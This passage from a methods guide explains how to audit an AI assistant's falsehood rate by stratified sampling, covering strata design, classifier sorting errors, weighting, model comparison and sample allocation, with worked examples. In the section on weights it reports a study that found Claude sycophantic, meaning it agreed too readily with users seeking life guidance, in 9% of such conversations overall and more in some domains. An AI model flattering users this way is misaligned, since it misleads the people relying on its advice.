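| Law, medicine and finance ("professional advice") | 10% | 6.1% |
| Professional advice and current events | 20% | 4.55% |
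| All queries | 100% | 1.31% |

The rate for law is 15% in every row. The 6.1% rate for "professional advice" is correct, but it hides the higher rate for law because nine out of ten queries in that category are about medicine or finance. Adding current events produces a stratum, which could be called "factual questions", with a rate below 5%.

The aggregate stays at 1.31% however the auditor merges strata or redraws their boundaries, so a reviewer who checks that the weights and rates produce the right total will find nothing wrong.

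Moving a boundary can have the same effect. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 legal queries concern tax, and that these account for 90 of the 150 legal falsehoods. If the auditor reclassifies them as finance, the rate for law falls from 15% to 7.5%. The rate for finance rises only from 4% to 6%, because that stratum is four times as large. Either classification is defensible, so the auditor could easily justify the change after seeing the results.

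### Too many strata

Dividing queries into finer strata can reveal errors that merging hides, but each new stratum leaves fewer labels for the others. Klearman and colleagues divided the documents in their medical test set into 326 clusters but had only 323 queries. This worked for finding subjects without any queries, which was one of their aims. It could not give a reliable error rate for most individual clusters, since they averaged less than one query each.

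Suppose an auditor divides 2,000 labels equally among forty strata, giving each 50. If three of the 50 responses in a stratum contain a falsehood, the measured rate is 6%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. The stratum's true rate could be lower than the rate for current events or higher than the rate for law. With five strata of 400 labels each, the interval around a measured rate of 6% would be about 4% to 9%. Getting that precision in all forty strata would take 16,000 labels.

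Some strata are also likely to look very good or very bad by chance, as with the 24 topics in the chat data. If all forty had a true rate of 6%, there would be an 84% chance that at least one showed no falsehoods, and a 70% chance that at least one had an observed rate of 14% or more. The auditor might praise the first and ask the developer to fix the second, although the model would be equally reliable in both.

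Barocas and colleagues note that an evaluation is much easier to design around a small number of important groups. In practice, an auditor can check whether the budget allows enough labels in each stratum to act on its result. If it doesn't, the auditor can merge strata with similar subjects and the same risk level, but should decide this beforehand and keep the high-stakes strata separate. Recording a more detailed subject for each query takes little extra work and lets others look for patterns later.

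### Choosing strata after seeing the results

An auditor who reads the errors before defining the strata can group them into one stratum, or split them up so that no stratum has a high error rate. Even in an honest search through dozens of possible groups, the one with the highest measured rate usually ranks first partly by chance.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed a procedure for checking such findings. Before looking at any errors, the auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. The auditor then uses a computer to search half of the examples for properties associated with unusually high or low error rates, and compares the differences in error rate with those that appear after randomly shuffling the properties. The auditor reports a property only if the difference has the same direction in the other half and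 is at least ten percentage points.

In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. Its error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others. The gap was 67 percentage points in the half of the data used to search for a pattern and 48 points in the half used to check it. The researchers had built the pattern into the test, so it was real, but the first half alone would have exaggerated the size of the gap.

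They also shuffled the errors so that no pattern could be real. With 41 candidate properties, the procedure still selected at least one property in 23% of trials. Checking against the second half reduced this to 8.5%.

The procedure also misses most moderate differences in small samples. In simulations based on audits of 115 to 160 examples, Repantis and colleagues found that it confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The example assistant's gap between law and medicine is only nine points. Failing to confirm a suspected bad group in a small sample therefore gives an auditor little reason to dismiss the suspicion.

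Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance. An auditor can do both in turn. If the errors in this year's audit suggest a problem with questions about drug interactions, the auditor can report that as a suspicion, define that group of questions in writing, and give it its own stratum in a new sample.

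### Signs of a convenient boundary

A reviewer should first ask when the auditor fixed the strata. A plan dated before labeling began is good evidence that the results did not influence the choice of strata. If the strata have changed since the last audit, the auditor should report the new results under both the old and the new definitions. If the change removes the stratum with the worst result, the auditor should give a particularly good explanation for it.

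Broad names such as "professional advice" or "general knowledge" are another warning sign, especially if the company advertises its product for one of the subjects they cover. If a group makes up a share s of a stratum with falsehood rate p, the reviewer can calculate that the group's own rate could be as high as p/s, capped at 100%. Law makes up a tenth of the example assistant's professional advice queries, so as many as 61% of legal answers could contain a falsehood even though the pooled rate is 6.1%.

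The reviewer should also look at what the auditor left out or put under "other". A large residual stratum with a low overall rate of false statements can hide a high rate among some of its queries, as any broad stratum can, and the audit gives no rate for excluded queries. If the table instead has dozens of tiny strata, a developer can dismiss every high rate as noise. When several of those strata cover related subjects, such as different areas of law, the reviewer can combine them to see whether the high rate persists.

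A reviewer can check this most directly by asking for the domain, risk level and label of every sampled query, along with the rule for borderline cases. The reviewer can then move each borderline query to the other stratum it might belong to and recalculate the rates with the appropriate weights. If the rate for law doubles when tax questions count as legal, the auditor should report both rates.

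## Sorting queries into strata

Once the strata have written definitions, the auditor assigns each query to a stratum. A popular assistant receives too many queries for people to read, so a language model does most of the sorting. Its mistakes distort the stratum rates, most of all in small strata such as law.

### Sorting many queries and fact-checking a few

In human coding, people read each query and apply the definitions. At one minute per query, 50,000 queries would take more than 800 hours. People also disagree about how to classify a query. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of people asking chatbots for advice, two annotators sorted 100 prompts into seven broad topics and chose the same topic for 76% of them.

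An auditor can avoid most of this work with two-phase sampling. In the first phase, the auditor draws a large random sample of queries and sorts them quickly, usually with a language model. The share of the sample in each stratum estimates that stratum's weight. In the second phase, the auditor draws a much smaller random sample from each stratum and has the responses fact-checked. The aggregate is again the weighted average of the stratum rates. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026), which applies the method to testing computer processors, notes that it is worthwhile when sorting takes fewer resources than the main measurement, or when later studies can reuse the sorting. An audit usually meets the first condition, because a model can sort a query in seconds while a fact-checker may need many minutes for one response.

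The first phase adds some uncertainty to the aggregate, since the weights are now estimates. The extra variance is approximately

(1/n) × Σ W_h × (p_h − P)²

where n is the number of sorted queries. For the example assistant this is tiny. With 200 fact-checked responses in each stratum, the standard error of the aggregate is 0.43 points whether the auditor sorts 2,000 queries or 50,000. But 2,000 queries would include only about 20 on law. To find 200 legal queries, the auditor has to sort about 20,000, so the rarest stratum determines how large the first phase must be.

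### How accurately models sort queries

In recent tests, language models sorted everyday conversations by topic with roughly 80% accuracy. In *ShareChat* (2025), a small Llama model sorted 100 English messages into 24 topics and matched human judgment on 82%. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tested three models on 200 simple conversations. GPT-4o-mini was right on 84%, GPT-5 on 81% and a larger Llama model on 77%. With a sample this size, the order of the first two may be due to chance.

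Real requests for advice seem to be harder to sort. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, which first used seven topics, the model's labels matched a human annotator's on 67% of prompts, while the two humans' labels matched each other on 76%. With 25 topics, the model matched a human on 58% to 60% of prompts, and the humans matched each other on 73%. The newest models may do better, but only a clearer definition will help where people disagree about the right stratum.

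In law, for example, switching from one classifying model to another could change the size of the stratum considerably. Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, collected 2,122 real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra had marked half of them as potentially legal, and the other half were a random sample of those it had marked as non-legal. GPT-5.6 Sol then found legal content in 1,367 of the conversations, which must include at least 306 of the 1,061 that Terra had marked as non-legal.

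Mohseni and Spanakis also trained small classifiers to detect requests for legal guidance. On 200 human-checked conversations, the best one found 79 of the 84 requests but wrongly flagged 26 of the other 116, a false-alarm rate of 22%. The rate would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic, because many of the 116 conversations discussed law without asking for guidance, and casual chat is easier to rule out. If it stayed at 22%, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags, since law might be 1% of ordinary queries.

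### What the classifier should see

As when assigning risk levels, the classifier should see the query and the earlier messages, but never the response. Suppose 50 of the example assistant's 150 false legal answers miss the legal point and read like everyday advice. A classifier that sees responses might put those 50 queries in casual chat. The falsehood rate for law would then drop from 15% to 10.5%, while the rate for casual chat would rise only from 0.50% to 0.56%.

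Earlier messages in a conversation matter because a query such as "What about the second option?" doesn't state its topic. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that, for the company's published statistics on ChatGPT use, a model classifies each message with up to ten earlier ones as context. OpenAI cuts every message to 5,000 characters. An auditor who does the same should make sure the cut doesn't remove a question typed below a long pasted contract.

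### Rules for hard cases

Conversations can change subject, so the auditor should sort each message separately, by what it asks the model to do. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), 40% of user messages in longer conversations were new requests, and some had nothing to do with what came before. Mohseni and Spanakis found that 31% of conversations seeking legal guidance did not ask for it in the opening message. Assigning each conversation to a single stratum would put many answers in the wrong stratum. Ren and colleagues assigned both answers in a conversation to the topic of its first question, so the topic rates they reported have this weakness.

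A conversation that contains several kinds of request can be classified by its last message, as OpenAI instructs its classifier to do. A follow-up such as "make it shorter" should stay in the law stratum if the text to be shortened is legal, since the new response will repeat the legal claims. A "thanks" can go in casual chat.

Models can miss a change of subject, especially late in a conversation. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models to find the joins. On one data set, scores ranged from 0.21 for a small Mistral model to 0.97 for OpenAI's o3, where 1 is perfect. Most models did worse when the join came later. These are older models, but an auditor should still check the sorting of long conversations separately.

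Queries should be sorted by the subject the response has to get right, whatever form the response takes. A request for a letter demanding the return of a deposit belongs in the law stratum, unlike a request for a courtroom scene in a novel, because a wrong deadline or a non-existent right in the letter could cost the tenant money. Drafting was the main request in 10% of the conversations with legal content that Mohseni and Spanakis studied.

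OpenAI's usage categories describe the kind of help a user wants, and law is not among them. The instructions list slides for a tax law conference under "other media", and a question about breakthroughs in cancer research under "specific info" instead of health. These categories are reasonable for studying how people use ChatGPT, but an auditor who used them would spread legal and medical queries across several strata.

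**Queries in several languages.** The same definitions should apply in every language, and the auditor should measure sorting errors separately for each major language. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's system for analysing conversations, reports 94% accuracy on 19,476 invented chats, with similar results across languages. Real messages are likely to be less tidy. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, had a model sort conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Accuracy ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India, though with about 50 conversations per country, the gap could be due to chance. Someone who reads the original language should check the labels, because the person who did so in this study read Urdu and Portuguese conversations in English translation and could have missed errors caused by translation.

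### How sorting errors dilute a small stratum

Suppose the example assistant's auditor uses a classifier that finds 80% of legal queries and wrongly puts 1% of all other queries in the law stratum. Out of 100,000 queries, 1,000 are about law and 99,000 are not. The classifier puts 800 of the legal queries in the law stratum, along with 990 queries that are not about law.

| True subject | Queries | Sorted as law | Falsehood rate | Falsehoods among those sorted as law |
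|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1,000 | 800 | 15% | 120 |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 990 | 1.17% | 11.6 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,790 | | 131.6 |

The group called "law" is now 1.79% of traffic, and 55% of its queries are not about law. Its falsehood rate is 131.6 / 1,790, or about 7.4%, which is half the true rate for legal queries and not far above the 6% for medicine. This assumes that sorting errors are unrelated to falsehoods, so that the 800 legal queries in the group get false answers as often as all legal queries do, and the 990 others as often as all other queries do.

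The classifier decides correctly whether a query is about law 98.8% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how many of the queries it sorts into law belong elsewhere. It would be even more accurate, at 99%, if it never sorted anything into law, because only 1% of queries are legal. Misclassified queries make up a large share of the law stratum because legal queries are so rare. If law were 10% of traffic, the same classifier would put 8,000 legal queries and 900 others in the stratum, so only about a tenth of the stratum would be misclassified.

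The classifier in *How People Use ChatGPT*, for example, found 78% of the conversations in which people were mainly expressing themselves, but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there.

As with merged strata, the aggregate stays at 1.31% as long as the weights and rates come from the same sorting. If the auditor combines the diluted rate of 7.4% with law's true weight of 1%, the aggregate falls to 1.26%.

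### When the missed queries are harder

Sorting errors may well be correlated with falsehoods. Someone who writes "my landlord changed the locks while I was at work" uses no legal terms, so the classifier and the assistant may both miss that this is a legal matter.

Suppose the 200 missed legal queries have a falsehood rate of 30%. They then account for 60 of the 150 legal falsehoods, leaving 90 among the 800 legal queries the classifier found. The measured rate for "law" falls to 101.6 / 1,790, or 5.7%, and law now looks safer than medicine. If all 200 missed queries went to casual chat, the rate there would rise only from 0.50% to 0.57%.

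Researchers who study discrimination also face this problem, because they often have to guess people's race from other data. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) gives the example of guessing race from where loan applicants live. Location is also related to income, and so to loan approval, which biases the estimated gap between groups. In simulations, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that this kind of error could reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Only two of the four methods it tested corrected the error reliably, and both used data on the outcome. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the missed queries led to falsehoods, as well as how accurately the queries were sorted.

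### Checking and correcting the sorting

The auditor should have people sort a random sample of queries from each group without seeing the classifier's choice. Mohseni and Spanakis's two reviewers saw the model's labels first, which may have made them more likely to agree. The results also need weighting if the sample contains equal numbers from groups of different sizes. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators agreed with a model's labels on 52% and 39% of such a sample. After weighting, estimated agreement across all conversations was 72% and 81%.

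The sample should come from the product's own traffic. OpenAI checked its classifier on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot. According to *How people use ChatGPT*, WildChat overstates the share of programming by a factor of four to seven, so a classifier's errors on WildChat may differ from its errors on other traffic.

The audit should publish a confusion matrix showing how many queries from each true stratum the classifier assigned to each stratum. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) did this for a model that identified speakers at city council meetings, which recognised 538 of 692 members of the public and mistook 63 of 1,069 officials for members of the public. The researchers used these counts to correct each city's figures, which made the main differences between cities larger.

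With such a table, the auditor can correct a stratum's share. If the classifier finds a share s of legal queries and wrongly includes a share f of the others, the measured share m of a stratum with true share W is

m = s × W + f × (1 − W), so W = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the example assistant, this gives (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.01, or 1%, the true share of legal queries. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the auditor estimates f from 1,000 non-legal queries and happens to find 15 errors instead of 10, the corrected share drops to 0.4%. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2018) also warns that the uncertainty grows quickly when a classifier finds less than 80% of a group.

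Another way to correct the share is to measure what proportion of each sorted group is really about law, which in the example is 44.7% of the "law" group and 0.2% of the rest. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* that this method is more accurate than the formula above when the checked sample comes from the same period, but biased once the true shares change. If law doubled to 2% of traffic, the old proportions would give a share of 1.35%, while the formula would still give 2%. An auditor who reuses last year's table should therefore use the formula.

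The falsehood rate needs a separate correction. If sorting errors are unrelated to falsehoods, the auditor can subtract the falsehoods expected among the 990 wrongly included queries and divide the remaining 120 by the 800 correctly included ones, which gives 15%. If the missed queries are harder, as in the last example, the same calculation gives only 11.3%, because it covers only the legal queries that the classifier found.

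A better method is to record the true subject of every fact-checked response. The auditor can then estimate how many responses across all groups are legal and how many of those contain a falsehood, and divide the second number by the first. This requires no assumption about which queries the classifier missed, but it is imprecise when the missed ones are rare. With 200 fact-checked responses from casual chat, a single legal one would represent about 400 queries, twice as many as the classifier missed.

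The auditor therefore has to search for missed high-stakes queries among those sorted as casual. If all 200 missed legal queries are in the casual group, they make up 0.25% of it. A random check of 1,000 casual queries would find two or three on average, with an 8% chance of finding none. If it found none, the group could still plausibly contain up to about 240 legal queries per 100,000 queries of all traffic, almost a quarter of the true number of legal queries.

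A second classifier, set to flag too many queries rather than too few, makes the search easier. It could flag any casual message that mentions a landlord, a visa or a dose, for example. Suppose it flags 2% of casual queries and catches 150 of the 200 missed legal ones. About 9% of the flagged queries would then be legal, and a check of 500 would find about 47. The auditor can sample the flagged queries separately, fact-check extra responses to them and count the legal ones towards law with the appropriate weight. The auditor still needs a smaller random check of the unflagged queries, since the second classifier will miss some legal ones too.

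If an audit doesn't publish a confusion matrix, a reviewer can ask for 50 random queries from the "law" group and read them. With the classifier in this example, roughly 28 of them would not be about law.

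## Choosing the weights for an overall rate

After sorting the queries, the auditor knows each stratum's share of traffic and can use it as the weight. Other weights can produce very different aggregates from the same stratum rates. The example assistant's aggregate is 1.31% with traffic weights and 5.7% if all five strata count equally.

### Traffic weights and equal weights

The traffic-weighted rate is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen response contains a falsehood, so a developer can multiply it by the number of responses in a day to estimate how many contain one.

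The equal-weighted rate is the chance of a falsehood for someone who asks about all five subjects equally often. Few people use an assistant that way, but the rate is a reasonable summary of a model's reliability across subjects, particularly before launch, when nobody knows what people will ask. Law accounts for 53% of the equal-weighted rate but only 11% of the traffic-weighted one, so a high falsehood rate in law is much easier to see in the equal-weighted rate.

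The equal-weighted rate depends on how the auditor drew the strata. Merging medicine, finance and law into a single "professional advice" stratum would cut it from 5.7% to 3.2%, while the traffic-weighted rate would stay the same.

Developers face a similar choice between rates and volume when they decide what to fix. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily, in about 38,000 conversations where people asked what to do in their lives. The rate was 9% overall, 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Although spirituality had the highest rate, Anthropic focused its training on relationships because that domain had the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of all the conversations and, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic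 ones.

Traffic weights also give heavy users more influence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analyses Bing Copilot data in which programming made up 5.1% of the least active users' conversations and 8.9% of the most active users'. An auditor who wants the rate for a typical user can count each person once. Anthropic did this in its guidance study by filtering a million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000.

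### Severity weights

Neither traffic weights nor equal weights reflect how much damage a falsehood can do. To include it, the auditor can give each stratum a severity score, c_h, and calculate the average number of severity points per response:

S = Σ W_h × p_h × c_h

The table uses invented scores for the example assistant.

| Stratum | Falsehoods per 100 responses | Severity score | Severity points per 100 responses | Share of points |
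|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Current events | 0.30 | 3 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Medicine | 0.30 | 20 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Finance | 0.16 | 10 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Law | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| All queries | 1.31 | | 10.4 | 100% |

The severity-weighted falsehood rate is the total of 10.4 points as a percentage of the maximum possible total. That maximum is 260 points, the total if all 100 responses contained a falsehood, so the rate is 10.4 / 260, or 4.0%.

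The main argument for severity weights is that they represent harm, which is usually the reason for auditing a high-stakes stratum. They also change what a developer has reason to fix. With severity weights, removing every falsehood from casual chat would lower the aggregate by 0.4 points, while halving the rate in medicine would lower it by 3.0. With traffic weights, the same changes would lower it by 0.40 and 0.15 percentage points, respectively.

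The main argument against weighting by severity is that someone has to choose the scores. Nothing in the audit shows that a false medical answer is 20 times as bad as a false remark in casual chat, and another auditor might choose 5 or 200. If law had a score above 40 instead of 10, it would replace medicine as the largest source of points. A developer who picks the scores after seeing the stratum rates can make almost any domain look unimportant.

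Traffic weights also involve a judgment about severity. They count a wrong film release date and a wrong drug dose as equally bad, which amounts to giving every error a severity score of 1. That seems harder to defend than a rough guess at severity.

A more serious weakness is that stakes vary within a domain. Anthropic analyzed about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 for researchers at Stanford. Anthropic reports that the researchers found over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when people sought professional guidance, particularly on law or finance. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, legal and financial guidance scored highest on the study's index of how critical each task was, yet slightly under a quarter of those conversations were high-stakes.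 A single score for law therefore overstates the harm from most false legal answers and understates it for the rest. Scoring the high-risk and low-risk parts of a domain separately would reduce the problem.

A severity total can also hide a change in a rare stratum. Law accounts for only 14% of the points despite its score of 10 and falsehood rate of 15%. If that rate doubled to 30%, a fall in the medical rate from 6% to 4.5% would leave the total unchanged.

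### Counting claims instead of responses

An auditor who reports the share of claims that are false changes the weights, perhaps without noticing, because each stratum then counts in proportion to the number of claims it produces. This gives more weight to domains with long answers.

Suppose the example assistant averages 2 claims per response in casual chat, 8 in current events, 12 in medicine, 10 in finance and 20 in law. A hundred responses then contain 360 claims.

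| Stratum | Share of responses | Share of claims | Falsehood rate by response | Falsehood rate by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 80% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Current events | 10% | 22% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Medicine | 5% | 17% | 6% | 0.50% |
| Finance | 4% | 11% | 4% | 0.40% |
| Law | 1% | 6% | 15% | 0.75% |
| All queries | 100% | 100% | 1.31% | 0.36% |

The last column assumes that each response with a falsehood contains exactly one false claim. Law's weight is more than five times as large as before, but the overall rate falls to 0.36% because most claims in a response with a falsehood are true. The gap between the legal and casual domains also narrows, from a factor of 30 in the share of responses that contain a falsehood to a factor of three in the share of claims that are false.

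The weights and the rates must use the same unit. If the auditor weighted the response-level rates by each stratum's share of claims, the overall rate would be 3.2%, which is neither the share of claims that are false nor the share of responses that contain a false claim. A reviewer can catch this error by asking for the number of claims and responses in each stratum.

Claim weights also complicate comparisons between models. Two models can answer the same queries at different lengths, as the systems Das and colleagues tested did, which gives each model its own weights.

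### Comparing two models

If one model has a lower falsehood rate than another in every stratum, it also has a lower overall rate under any shared set of weights. The difference between the overall rates is Σ w_h × (p_h − q_h), where w_h is the weight of stratum h, p_h is the first model's rate in that stratum, and q_h is the second model's. Every p_h − q_h is negative, so the sum is negative too.

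Comparing models by their overall rates fails if each model has its own weights. Suppose a professional assistant's falsehood rate is one-fifth lower than the example assistant's in every stratum. Its traffic is 60% casual chat, 15% current events, 10% medicine, 10% finance and 5% law. Weighted by that traffic, its overall rate is 2.00%, compared with 1.31% for the example assistant, so the better model looks worse. With the example assistant's weights, its overall rate would be 1.05%.

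Different products attract different questions. In the publicly shared conversations that *ShareChat* collected, requests for information made up 63.3% of the total on the search assistant Perplexity, 42.8% on xAI's Grok and 34.2% on ChatGPT. If a buyer compares two developers' own overall rates, any difference may therefore come from their customers' questions as much as from their models.

When two models each do better in some strata, the weights can determine which has the lower overall falsehood rate. Suppose a second assistant has a falsehood rate of 0.2% in casual chat and 8% in medicine, and matches the example assistant in the other three strata.

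| | Example assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Medicine | 6% | 8% |
| Aggregate with traffic weights | 1.31% | 1.17% |
| Aggregate with equal weights | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Severity points per 100 responses | 10.4 | 12.2 |

The rival model has a lower overall falsehood rate with traffic weights, but a higher one with the other two sets of weights. Per 1,000 responses, it produces 2.4 fewer falsehoods in casual chat and one more in medicine. It is therefore less harmful only if a medical falsehood is less than 2.4 times as bad as a casual one.

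Calculating this break-even point is a good way to use severity scores without agreeing on them. People who disagree about whether medicine deserves a 5 or a 50 can probably agree that it deserves more than 2.4, which would make the example assistant the better choice. If the break-even point were 15, the auditor would have to report that the ranking depends on the scores.

### When usage changes

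Traffic weights can also make a model appear to improve when it is getting worse. Suppose that in the year after the first audit, casual chat grows from 80% to 90% of the example assistant's traffic, the other shares halve, and the falsehood rate in every stratum rises by a fifth.

| Stratum | Weight, first year | Weight, second year | Stratum rate, first year | Stratum rate, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
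| Casual chat | 80% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Current events | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3.6% |
| Medicine | 5% | 2.5% | 6% | 7.2% |
| Finance | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Law | 1% | 0.5% | 15% | 18% |

The traffic-weighted overall rate falls from 1.31% to 1.09%. The developer could truthfully announce a 17% drop in the falsehood rate, even though every kind of question is now more likely to get a false answer.

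Keeping the first year's weights solves this. The second year's overall rate is then 1.57%, a fifth higher than before. Statistical agencies similarly measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, so that a change in what people buy does not look like a change in prices.

The auditor can also separate the effect of the change in usage from the effect of the higher stratum rates. With the new weights and the old rates, the aggregate would be 0.91%, so the change in usage lowered it by 0.40 percentage points. The higher stratum rates then raised it by 0.18 points. Changing the rates first would give a somewhat different split, so the auditor should state the order.

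The falling aggregate rate also doesn't measure how many people are affected. A domain's share of traffic can halve while its number of questions stays the same. If total traffic doubled from 100,000 responses to 200,000, there would still be 1,000 legal responses, and 180 of them would contain a falsehood, up from 150. The total number of responses with a falsehood would rise from 1,310 to 2,172.

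Fixed weights gradually become outdated, and a new kind of use has no old weight. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. An auditor can handle such changes by updating the weights every few years and reporting that year's overall rate under both the old and the new weights. Between updates, the audit should still report the rate weighted by current traffic beside the fixed-weight rate, since only the current rate describes what users now receive.

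### What people ask chatbots

An auditor with access to a product's logs can measure its traffic weights directly. Outside auditors may have to rely on published data, which covers broad types of use well but high-stakes domains poorly.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published the first large study of ChatGPT traffic, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in 2025. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations. OpenAI has since released newer figures, for which a model classified a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives these shares:

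| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Usage can change enough in two years to distort a traffic-weighted comparison. The published trends are not entirely stable either. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that information seeking rose less than earlier data showed.

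OpenAI's categories cannot supply weights for an audit by domain because neither law nor money has its own label. Health shares a label with fitness, beauty and self-care. Current events fall under "specific info" with historical facts and famous people, according to the definitions listed on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The data also probably underrepresents business use because it leaves out business accounts, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Business use would include questions from law firms and banks with company accounts.

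Other researchers have measured health separately. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full histories of 300 regular users in the United States and Europe. A study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, let software find the topics. OpenAI's own estimate comes from a report described in Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026).

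| Source | What counts as health | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude conversations seeking personal guidance on health | 1.6% |
| OpenAI, in Medical Economics | ChatGPT messages about health care | More than 5% |
| Karnam and colleagues | Conversations about health, with mental health counted separately | 10.1% |
| Rutgers University | Conversations mainly about health and medicine | 10.2% |
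| *How People Use ChatGPT*, Brazil | Conversations in health-related clusters | 17.3% |
| Rutgers University | Conversations about health, including emotional support | 22% |

Sampling error explains little of this range. The two Rutgers figures come from the same project, and the higher one uses a broader definition. Anthropic's figure is low because its study excluded requests for objective information, such as what a drug does. The units also differ, since OpenAI counts messages and the others count conversations. Health would make up a larger share of messages than of conversations if conversations about it were longer than average.

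The definition of medical questions could decide whether the example assistant passes its 2% limit. If medicine's weight were 10.2% instead of 5%, with the difference taken from casual chat, the aggregate would be 1.60%. If the weight were 22%, the aggregate would be 2.2% and the assistant would fail. In practice, a broader definition would also lower the medical rate by bringing in easier questions, so an auditor should never combine a published share with a stratum rate that uses a different definition.

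Figures for money and law are even harder to use. Karnam and colleagues put finance at 9.4% of conversations. In the four-country study, the share for finance and earning ranged from 3.3% in Nigeria to 17.7% in India, but this includes advice on making money online, which few auditors would put in the same stratum as questions about pensions. Rutgers University found that 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. Just over half of those, or about 4% of all conversations, concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Law alone must be smaller by an unknown amount. Anthropic's guidance study has separate categories for health, finance and law, but it covers only the 6% of conversations in which people asked what they should do.

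There is some evidence that use is moving towards high-stakes subjects. Karnam and colleagues found that health's share of conversations was a third higher with GPT-4o than with the earlier GPT-3.5, while programming's share was about half as large. All their participants were regular users, so the trend may differ among occasional users. If medicine's share of the example assistant's traffic rose by a third, displacing casual chat, the overall rate would rise from 1.31% to 1.40% even if the model stayed the same.

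The mix also varies within a year and within a day. Anthropic (2026) found that tax-related requests to Claude surged just before the American filing deadline of April 15. In the Rutgers data, the share of conversations about health peaks at about one in eight around 5 and 6 a.m. An auditor who takes the weights from one week in April could give tax questions far too much influence, so the sample of traffic should cover all hours and, if possible, a full year.

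Local figures need particular care because finer breakdowns, such as topics by US state, use fewer messages and so vary more, according to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*. The public WildChat collection, which overrepresents programming, may also underrepresent practical guidance. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), requests for practical guidance make up 14.7% of WildChat's Australian conversations, about half their share in OpenAI's global data.

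An auditor without access to the logs can calculate the overall rate with several plausible sets of weights and report the range. If the assistant meets its limit with some sets and exceeds it with others, a reviewer should ask the developer for the actual shares before accepting either result.

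## Dividing the audit sample among the strata

With the strata and their weights settled, the auditor has to decide how many responses to fact-check in each stratum. Suppose the budget for the example assistant is 2,000 labels. The weighted average of the stratum rates is correct on average under any allocation that includes every stratum, as Neyman showed, so the allocation affects only precision. The variance of the aggregate, which is the square of its standard error, is

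V = Σ W_h² × σ_h² / n_h

where n_h is the number of labels in stratum h and σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of the labels there. The standard deviation is zero if no response in the stratum contains a falsehood and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half of them do.

### Proportional allocation

Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the labels equals its share of traffic:

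n_h = n × W_h

For the example assistant, casual chat gets 1,600 labels, current events 200, medicine 100, finance 80 and law 20. The standard error of the aggregate is 0.250 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.254 of a simple random sample. A simple random sample would need only 65 more labels to reach the same standard error.

The gain is small because proportional allocation removes only the variance that comes from differences between the stratum rates, which is about 3% of the total for the example assistant.

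### Neyman allocation

Neyman's rule minimises the variance of the aggregate for a fixed number of labels. One more label in stratum h lowers V by about W_h² × σ_h² / n_h². If that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor can improve the aggregate by moving a label from the second to the first. No such move helps once W_h × σ_h / n_h is the same in every stratum, which gives

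n_h = n × W_h σ_h / Σ W_h σ_h

Under proportional allocation, one more legal label would lower the variance about 26 times as much as one more casual label. Neyman's rule therefore moves labels out of casual chat, dividing the 2,000 labels among the five strata as 1,166, 353, 245, 162 and 74. This lowers the standard error to 0.216 percentage points. Proportional allocation would need about 2,670 labels to reach the same standard error.

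### Equal allocation and a compromise

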